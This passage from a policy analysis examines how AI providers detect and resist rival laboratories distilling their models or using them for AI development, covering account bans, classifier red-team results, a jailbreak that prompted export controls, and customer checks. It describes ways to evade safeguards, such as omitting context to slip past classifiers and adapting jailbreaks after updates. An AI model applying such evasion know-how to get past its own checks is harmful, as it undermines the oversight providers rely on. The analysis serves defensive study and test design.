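Detection usually came after the campaigns had collected a lot of data. The earliest activity that OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, though it may have found those requests only later in its records. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. Johnson reported that the number of suspicious users rose from 4,000 to 15,000 in the last few days of the campaign.

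Alibaba's campaign lasted longer. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that it ran from April 22 to June 5, about six weeks. The September report gives a count of 151 million exchanges between May and July, so Alibaba was evidently still collecting data after the period in the letter. Exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day, and each day of delay at that peak could have given Alibaba as many more examples.

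Anthropic caught MiniMax at an earlier stage, before the company had released the model it was training, but the campaign had already passed 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says its own research produced large gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. By that measure, it detected the campaigns but did not stop them in time to deny the laboratories much of the benefit.

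Bans often interrupted access only briefly. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of a research platform that served virologists in unsupported regions regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users still reached Claude through other companies with privacy agreements.

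OpenAI now removes accounts on a much larger scale, and it described its approach on November 20, 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI looks for connections between requests and accounts and then acts against the whole group, banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The number rose sharply over the summer. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), describes the goal as giving distillers less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

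The number of bans is a poor measure of how well this works. It could be high because OpenAI finds most of the accounts, or because operators replace them so easily that it has to keep banning new ones. A better measure would be how many exchanges an account completes before the provider removes it. In the February campaigns against Claude, the average was about 670. At that rate, a distiller needs about 1,500 accounts to collect a million exchanges. If the provider cut the average to 67, the distiller would need about 15,000 accounts, and each would have to pass the sign-up checks.

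Bans and filters can also push a rival to other models or providers. Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. However, the US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, even though Anthropic launched Fable 5 with stronger distillation classifiers.

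The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Anthropic abandoned a similar practice of secretly degrading answers to requests for help with AI development. The case for it is stronger with distillation, because someone collecting a million answers can't check each one carefully. But the same advisory describes companies with sophisticated systems that test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

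### Sharing clues between companies

A provider acting alone may see only part of a project. While preparing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu collected solutions to security problems from another company's model and mainly used Claude to grade them. The other company could not see the grading, and to Anthropic it might have looked like someone comparing two products.

Customers also split work across providers for purposes other than distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was disrupting a growing number of groups that appeared to use several AI models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short suggested replies. Some operators also route requests by what each model will accept. The virology platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic never received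 the most alarming requests.

Companies have started to share information about distillation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in April. OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. The US agencies want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity in the same way.

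An indicator can be a network address, a payment detail or a prompt template that a campaign uses repeatedly. Companies can exchange these without revealing much about honest customers. Network addresses can go out of date quickly because a proxy service can change them within a day. A prompt template stays useful longer because the distiller has to rebuild part of its pipeline to replace it.

Providers would find it harder to share information about development help. The most useful evidence would often be the customer's own confidential code, and sharing it could reveal an innocent company's work to a competitor. Competition law is another reason for caution, because a few large companies would be agreeing on which potential rivals to cut off. Providers could instead exchange only scrambled account identifiers and a level of suspicion. That would help them combine the two odds of 1 to 52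 in the illustration, but only if the customer used the same payment card or some other matching detail at both companies.

Rules can also close some of the gaps created by splitting work. As 日本時事新聞 reported, OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since November 20, forbid customers from using its models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for an alternative to its own AI. The ban applies even if someone else trains the model, so a company that only used OpenAI's models to grade answers for Zhipu would be in breach. But these uses all produce or improve training material, so the policy still doesn't clearly cover an engineer who asks for help with a slow training job.

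### Would the same methods find development help?

Some of this success would probably carry over. Payment cards, network addresses and timing can link accounts whether their users are collecting answers or repairing a cluster scheduler. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI connected even though each seemed to have its own specific use. Many of them were active in narrow time windows. However, the investigators were looking into suspected hacking, where the subject of the requests is itself a warning sign.

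Anthropic has also found rival developers using Claude for engineering work. Alibaba used it to help build internal infrastructure for model development and to advance its research on model architectures. Zhipu used it to improve its post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills and behaviour. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. All these companies were also distilling Claude, and Anthropic doesn't say which activity it noticed first. The cases therefore show that a provider already investigating a company can find it using the model for development work, but they don't show that such use would have started the investigation.

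The search is much easier when the provider knows which organisation to look for. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Staff could review 35 projects individually, which would be impossible for all of Claude's traffic. The same search could work for a list of known frontier developers if the provider can connect them to their accounts.

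The provider also has more chances to identify a customer the longer the work continues. A distiller may collect enough data in weeks, but engineers need help for as long as the project lasts. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that someone makes an identifying mistake, such as leaving a company name in a file, and the provider notices it. The chance of this happening at least once is about 19% over four weeks and 74% over six months. The real weekly chance could fall as the developer learns, or rise as more of its staff get access.

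If two accounts work on the same private software during a long project, the same unusual functions and file names will also keep appearing in both. A provider could find these overlaps with the fingerprinting methods that model developers use to remove duplicates from training text. It would have to ignore the open-source code that thousands of honest customers share, and anyone who rewrote the code thoroughly for each account would be hard to catch this way.

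The case against detection relies partly on volume. A rival with 500 engineers who each run one Claude Code session per working day, with about 40 actions per session, would produce 20,000 actions a day, about 1/150 of Alibaba's peak. That still adds up to roughly 2.5 million actions over six months, but any software company with 500 engineers could produce as many, with requests just as varied. The rival may never reuse a template or send thousands of prompts that target one narrow skill.

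A more serious problem is that the known campaigns also involved hidden identities and forbidden locations. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a laboratory in China has to conceal its access, and much of the evidence comes from that concealment. Fake names, bulk-created accounts and proxy addresses are suspicious whatever the customer asks the model to do. A rival in California can open accounts in its own name and pay with a company card. Those accounts are already linked, and there is no hidden identity for the provider to uncover. Anthropic also expects some other frontier developers to be substantial customers.

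Anthropic's rules exclude Chinese laboratories as whole organisations, so it doesn't need to separate their AI development requests from requests for payroll code. When a permitted customer also builds frontier models, Anthropic has to judge from the code itself which requests help with that development, which is harder than linking the customer's accounts.

Distillation may also reduce a rival's need for the provider's help. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If distillation makes a rival's model good enough to do this kind of engineering, the rival can run it on its own computers, where no American provider can see the work. Stopping distillation early would then also limit later development help that the provider could not detect.

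## Testing the safeguards against deliberate evasion

A rival developer blocked by a classifier will try to get around it, so a safeguard also needs testing by people trying to beat it. Testers have spent thousands of hours attacking classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and the best of these classifiers have held up well. No test of the classifier for frontier AI development has been published, so any estimate of its robustness has to start from the results in these other fields.

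### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

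Human testers also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works on most or all forbidden requests. That prototype refused many more harmless requests, so the human result and the low overhead come from different systems. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for about a week. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

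The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, followed in January 2026. A lightweight probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used roughly a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on everything. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. Within a year, Anthropic had made the safeguard much less burdensome for itself and its customers without an obvious loss of robustness, at least for a subject that a classifier can recognise.

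### Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards

The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 use the same two-stage design. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it expected them to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks for most of the testing. Its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so when a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model lacked the ability. Some testers attacked Fable 5, while others attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

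| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
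| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, and about five more looking for a universal one | One working attack on the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

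The testers' skill seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts. The public bounty produced one success for every 500 hours of work, whereas the UK institute's specialists found a partial jailbreak within hours. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. A provider that relied on that test would have concluded that its safeguards were perfect on single requests.

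The UK institute called its findings interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time it took, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Bounty participants had no API access and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could do so, and it could also split a task into parts. Its 5% figure is therefore probably the best guide to how a persistent evader would do, but it covers only short tasks.

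The classifiers were also slow to react in long tasks. ExploitBench is a benchmark in which a model tries to build attacks on part of the Chrome browser. Nobody was trying to hide the purpose of the runs, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410, but only after 27 turns on average. This may be soon enough in cybersecurity, since a half-finished attack is often of little use. But 27 turns could easily be enough to find out why a training job is slow, and the rival would keep the fix after the flag.

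### The June export-control order

On Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night about a report by its own researchers, and that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

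Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was.

An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar for national security threats that other models did not surpass. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

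In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other companies' models had the same abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in calls with officials. When Anthropic later tested this claim, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

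Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to end, partly because other models could do similar work.

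The evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the jailbreak added, since anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison. The government had a better case on how Anthropic responded. A bypass found within three days of launch may itself be harmless, but nobody could yet know whether the same approach would unlock something worse.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic added the classifier and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

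Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. This was partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it.

The dispute arose over a request that the safeguards were supposed to block but that looked like ordinary programming. Such requests are difficult borderline cases in cybersecurity, but in frontier AI development they make up most of what safeguards would have to block.

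### OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction

OpenAI published its most recent robustness figures in its November 20 post on distillation. The company had six attacking models try to extract its own models' hidden reasoning. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see, and they adapted to what the target did.

日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
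|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier turn | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each of the 16,000 requests in July's extraction campaign had succeeded at the first rate for earlier turns, the operators would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning. At the new rate they would have obtained 32, too few to be much use as training data. The two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each defence contributed.

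OpenAI has some evidence that a model's full reasoning is worth protecting. It trained one model on the full reasoning of an Astra-class model and another on the summaries that customers can see. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the model trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. With a small allowance, the model trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. The benefit of full reasoning to a distiller therefore depends on how much reasoning the copied model is allowed to do.

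The defence also affects honest developers. If their software changes an earlier part of a conversation, for example by replacing old messages with a summary, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI did not publish how often its safeguards block legitimate requests. Anthropic, which introduced similar protections in October, put its own rate below 0.1% and said that the amount of reasoning extracted on its platform had fallen by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

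OpenAI's test measures how well its models protect hidden reasoning, not whether they refuse to help with AI development. Protecting reasoning is also a different kind of problem, because OpenAI knows exactly which text it wants to keep secret and can check whether that text has leaked into an answer. It can also change its API to block some routes to the reasoning. A provider that wants to withhold help with AI development has no secret text to look for, and it can't block the route to that help, because customers use the same one for all their other programming.

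### What carries over to development help

An attacker in biology or cybersecurity has to get recognisable content past the classifier. Even if the request is heavily disguised, a useful answer will usually contain the dangerous method, so the provider has a second chance to catch it. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces appeared together.

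A customer seeking help to develop a rival model may only need to leave out clues about the project's scale and purpose. This is hardly a jailbreak, because the classifier correctly classifies the text it receives. The 5% success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker is therefore very weak evidence of how often such omissions would work.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people can obtain it. Leaving out context would score high on the last three. The first score depends on how much better the restricted model is than the models a rival can use freely.

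That comparison also limits the benefit of evasion. Leaving out context makes the model's advice worse, and engineers must spend time removing revealing details from their files and adapting the answers to the real project. The rival could instead give the full context to Claude Opus 5, which has no such classifier. Evasion makes sense only if Fable 5 is more useful with partial context than Opus 5 is with all of it. So a safeguard that a determined engineer can always get around may still work if doing so takes enough effort and makes the advice enough worse.

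Anthropic seems to have had something like this in mind. The system card says its safeguards "reduce the incentive" for other frontier developers to use Fable 5 for significant AI research. It cites this, along with the ban in Anthropic's terms, as a moderate reason to think that a misaligned Claude is unlikely to do serious damage inside those companies. But the card doesn't measure how much the incentive falls.

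Development help may still be easier to stop than hacking, because a long project gives the provider more chances to detect it, while a hacker may need only one working attack. Suppose a disguise gets each request past the classifier 99% of the time and the errors are independent. A hacker who sends 50 requests has about a 60% chance of never being flagged. A rival that sends 2,000 would be flagged about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

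The provider can then respond to the account as well as the request. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that, for users flagged as potentially high risk, the company can make the model's refusals more cautious and extend them to a wider range of work with both good and bad uses. A provider could do the same for suspected rivals. It would accept more mistaken refusals on a few hundred accounts, some belonging to honest companies, to avoid them on all the others.

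Updates to the classifier also make long projects harder to hide. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. If a provider changed its classifier every month and a rival needed five days to adapt each time, one engineer would spend about a quarter of their working time updating the jailbreak. That would ruin a small team's project, but a company with 500 engineers could easily assign one to do this work for everyone else.

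Time also helps the evader. The UK institute went from single answers to parts of longer tasks in about two days, and a rival would have months to learn which requests pass, so it is hard to say in advance whether long access favours the provider. Leaving out context seems likely to defeat a classifier that checks one request at a time, but a provider that keeps a record of each account has a reasonable chance of catching a rival that gets careless. A test could measure how much work the rival finishes before it is caught.

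### A fair test

A useful test would give skilled engineers a real training project and a time limit, and score how much of the work they complete and how many of their accounts the provider bans. Planted projects, described earlier as a way to measure recall, would be a good start, but recall doesn't show how much help the engineers got from the model. A classifier could reach 100% recall by flagging every account on the last day of a project, after the engineers had already got the help they needed.

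The engineers should have experience training large models, and each team should include someone experienced in defeating safeguards, since Fable 5's cyber results depended so much on who was testing. The time limit should be at least several weeks, because a two-day test would miss any detection that builds up over time and make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

The project also has to be large enough to count as frontier development. If the testers train a small model on 64 chips, a good classifier should allow it. A real frontier run would cost far too much, but a developer could supply the code, logs and settings from one it has already finished. The testers would repair faults, speed up parts of the system and choose settings for the next run. The organisers could score most of this automatically, for example by running the repaired code on a smaller cluster or comparing the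 chosen settings with known results.

Four groups of teams would make the results easy to interpret:

- Teams in the first group use the best model with the safeguard off.
- Teams in the second use the same model with the safeguard on, and try to evade it.
- Teams in the third use only the fallback model, with nothing to hide.
- Teams in the fourth do similar but permitted work, such as scaling up a weather model, with the safeguard on.

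Let *U* be the average amount of work completed by teams with unrestricted access, *E* the amount completed by the evaders, and *F* the amount completed with the fallback model. The safeguard's effect is then

share of the advantage withheld = (*U* − *E*) / (*U* − *F*).

Suppose the unrestricted teams finish 80 tasks out of 100, the evaders 74 and the fallback teams 60. The better model makes 20 extra tasks possible, and the safeguard has withheld 6 of them, or 30%. If the evaders finish fewer than 60, a sensible rival would switch to the fallback model, so the provider has withheld the whole advantage. That is the most it can withhold while the fallback remains on sale. The organisers could repeat the calculation with the best open-weight model in place of the fallback, because no provider can withdraw an open-weight model.

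The organisers should score bans separately. When the provider bans an account, the team should be able to open another in any way the test rules allow, and the organisers should record how long this takes and what it costs. They should also record how long each account lasts and how many permitted teams lose theirs, because a provider that bans all the evaders in the first week still fails if it also bans half the weather modellers.

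The provider's reviewers should not know which accounts are part of the test, but they should be free to update the classifier during the test, as they would against a real rival. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could hold the list of accounts. It could publish the scores without describing the evasion methods that worked, much as Anthropic's system card did for cybersecurity.

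Such a test would be expensive because it would need many teams to account for differences in ability. If scores within a group vary with a standard deviation of 10 tasks, the organisers need about 16 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 tasks at the usual 5% significance level. With two engineers per team and six weeks of work, four groups of that size would take about 15 years of engineers' time. Having the same teams work under several conditions, on matched sets of tasks, would reduce that time considerably.

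A provider could begin with a much smaller version, using three or four teams of evaders. This would not measure the safeguard's effect precisely, but if every team finished the project without being flagged, the provider would know that its classifier does not stop competent engineers who are trying to avoid it.

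## Checking who the customer is

An engineer can leave the size of a cluster out of a request, but someone still has to open the account and pay the bill. If a provider knows that a rival developer is behind an account, it can cut off access without working out what each request was for. Anthropic has cut off at least two American competitors this way.

### Rivals that buy in their own name

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and prompts about subjects such as self-harm. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*,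 OpenAI said that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry and that its own API remained available to Anthropic.

Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is hard to apply, because OpenAI described its past use in almost the same words. Evaluations can also help a rival improve its product, and WIRED's sources said OpenAI used the results to adjust its own models.

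Anthropic knew the customer was OpenAI but still had to decide which uses to allow. Knowing who the customer is makes limits on use easier to enforce. Anthropic could give OpenAI a separate account for evaluations, cap the account's usage and disable coding agents on it. A benchmark consists of fixed questions, so a two-hour debugging session on that account would stand out.

In January 2026, engineers at xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes an email from cofounder Tony Wu telling staff to expect "a hit on productivity". Storyboard18 reported that Wu believed Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. The email is some evidence that a cutoff hurts a rival, though Wu also expected the cutoff to push xAI to build its own coding models.

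The cutoff was also easy to get around. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* describes xAI engineers who kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. The Information, which broke the story, based its account of a "cat-and-mouse game" on six people involved with the work. Engineers with personal accounts don't need false identities, because they can use their own names and payment cards.

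Providers don't always want to cut off a rival they have identified. By August 2026, Musk's company SpaceX owned both xAI and Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken those terms before. But on December 3, Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported a new deal that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build. Anthropic had continued to supply Claude to Cursor after the acquisition, according to the market research company IDC (2026).

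OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control at Cursor. Such a clause is useful because the provider only has to show that the customer has a new owner, not how anyone used the model.

### Ownership and nationality

Anthropic has a broader ownership rule for customers from regions where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. It introduced the rule in September 2025 because companies from these regions were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) excludes any organisation whose owners control it from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

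Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in London. If Anthropic multiplied the shares, the Beijing company's stake in the start-up would be 36% (0.6 × 0.6), which is below 50%, even though it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The broader wording about control should still cover the start-up, but Anthropic would first have to find out about both layers of ownership.

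The rule also selects customers by region, which is only loosely related to whether they build frontier models. It covers the European sales office of a Chinese furniture maker but not a frontier developer in California. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect, and the rule was certainly right to cover at least one of them. But Alibaba still collected 28.8 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts between April and June 2026. The rule justified banning those accounts but didn't help Anthropic find them.

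Nationality is a separate question, since a Chinese citizen may work for an American company. When the June export-control order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, it could not check users' nationality in real time. Many Claude users were also other companies' staff or customers. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their own AI users.

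### Four steps of a customer check

Banks must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who their customers are, who owns them and what they do. An AI provider could take the same steps in order and then keep reviewing the account. Three kinds of customer illustrate how much each step would reveal: a subsidiary of an excluded laboratory, an independent contractor working for a rival, and a shell company, which exists only on paper to hide who is behind it.

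| Step | Subsidiary | Contractor | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real company, perhaps with an unfamiliar name | A real company with its own history | A registered company and a director with a valid passport |
| Ownership | The parent, if the records are complete | Nothing, since the rival owns no shares | Often only a stand-in owner |
| Stated purpose | Probably ordinary software work | The client, if the contractor is honest | A plausible invented business |
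| Continuing review | Logins or code that point to the parent | Code that names the client | Far more activity than the business would need |

Anthropic already verifies the identity of some individual users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in "a few use cases", and sometimes for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges or student cards, which would name an employer or a university. The check can therefore confirm who a user is without revealing that they work for xAI.

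Identity checks could still make it much harder to open accounts in bulk. If each document could verify only one account, a network of 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 documents and, where Anthropic asked for a selfie, a person whose face matched each document.

Ownership checks work best on subsidiaries, because many countries keep company registers and a large laboratory's foreign offices are rarely secret. A contractor working for a rival can pass the check without lying, since the rival doesn't own it. If the contractor uses Claude on the rival's training code, it is breaking Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic has to ask about the contractor's clients to find out.

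Asking customers their purpose is worthwhile even though they can lie, because a provider could write its contract so that a false answer is reason enough to end access. Suppose a company says it builds accounting software, and a reviewer later finds a training log with 4,096 processes. The provider may not be able to prove that the log belongs to a rival's frontier model, but it can show that the company gave a false answer.

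Reviewing customers after sign-up matters because their ownership can change. Cursor was independent when it signed its contract with OpenAI, but nearly four years later it belonged to the owner of a rival. A provider that checked ownership only at sign-up would have missed the change if the sale had been private. Later review is also the only step likely to expose a shell company, for example when a firm with two employees and no product uses as much of the model as a large engineering department.

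These checks can also make a classifier's flags more reliable by narrowing the group it has to examine, as focusing on the largest accounts does. Suppose the checks identify 500 customers that train large models, 30 of which are rivals. If a classifier caught 95% of the rivals and wrongly flagged as many as 10% of the other customers, about 38% of the customers it flagged would be rivals. The provider would still miss any rival that the checks left out of the group.

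### Customers behind other companies

All four steps apply to the company that signs the contract, which may not be the one using the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it also had to restore the model on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers on these platforms open an account with the cloud company and pay it. If one of them sells a coding tool that a rival's engineer uses, both the cloud company and the toolmaker are between Anthropic and the engineer.

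The xAI cutoff in Cursor shows that a provider can sometimes block a customer that uses its models through another company's product. Cursor presumably knew which of its users worked for xAI, since companies often buy group subscriptions to coding tools for their staff. Blackbox AI might have known less about the engineers who came to it afterwards, or had less reason to ask about them.

One solution is for the intermediary to label each user's requests with a fixed code, such as 7F3A. The provider can then gather evidence about that user over several months without learning their name. If the evidence becomes strong enough, the provider can ask the intermediary to check who the user is. This protects honest users' privacy and keeps the provider from mistaking ten unrelated students for one suspicious customer.

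However, the intermediary loses revenue whenever it reports a user, and a dishonest intermediary can give the same user a new code each week. The provider could test for this by opening accounts with the intermediary under different names and checking whether each account's code stays the same. The provider would also need a penalty, such as ending the intermediary's contract, but that would also cut off all the honest users.

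A provider can sometimes remove the intermediary. IDC noted that under OpenAI's original plan, developers could have kept using its models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys. Each developer would then have had an OpenAI account, so OpenAI would have known more about them than when Cursor bought access on their behalf.

### Trusted access for AI researchers

Under trusted access, the provider keeps its safeguards on for most customers and lifts some for those who apply and pass a check. Anthropic handles Mythos 5 this way. After the export-control order, it restored the model first to some US organisations that the government had approved.

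Anthropic's support pages describe no such programme for AI developers, so we can only guess what one would require. An academic would probably have to prove their identity and get the university to confirm their position. They would probably also have to describe the project and say who pays for it, who else will use the account and how much computing power is available. A university post doesn't rule out a link to a rival, because professors consult for companies and some laboratories receive free computing time from them.

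A small developer would have to show who owns it, what it is training and at what scale. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the developer rents 64 of them for 30 days and gets 40% of that speed, it can perform about 6.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,500 times fewer than the 10²⁶ that US policy has used as a threshold for very large models. An invoice from the cloud company would prove that the developer rented those chips, but no document could prove that it has no others.

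The provider could address this by limiting what it unlocks, for example by helping only with a declared project of up to 64 chips and keeping the classifier running to look for signs of anything larger. A log from 4,096 chips would then contradict the customer's application, whereas in ordinary traffic the same log could come from a permitted customer.

Switching the classifier off completely for approved customers would be a mistake, because rivals have more reason than most people to apply. Suppose 30 of 300 applicants are secretly working for rivals. If the check rejects 80% of these and 10% of the honest applicants, it approves 6 rivals and 243 others. About one approved customer in 40 would be a rival, compared with one in 5,000 among all customers in the earlier illustration.

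Some applicants would pass every check, and the provider would still face a hard decision. Nathan Lambert, who criticized the hidden safeguard, could easily prove his identity and his work on open models, but the provider couldn't tell from any document whether open models count as competition.

### Monitoring by cloud computing providers

Frontier training needs a large cluster, and many developers rent one from a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cloud company could probably tell whether a job is large-scale training, and how much computation it has used, without reading the customer's code. It could do this from billing and technical data it mostly has already. An AI provider may see the customer's code, but it can't see the cluster the job runs on.

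In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who use more than a certain amount of computation. The companies already bill by chip-hours, which they can convert into total operations. They would verify who these customers are, watch for fraud, keep records and report those that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Officials would update the threshold as training became more efficient. Cloud companies can shut off rented computing power at any time, which isn't possible with exported chips.

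A customer could stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several cloud companies. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that the companies compare customers approaching the threshold. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. AI providers could use the same method to compare lists of suspected rivals.

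Part of this was briefly US policy. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also called for foreign resellers to identify their customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examined how cloud companies could recognise a training run that a customer had deliberately split up. They make five assumptions:

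- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- These companies can record basic measurements of each job, such as its computation and the traffic between machines.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

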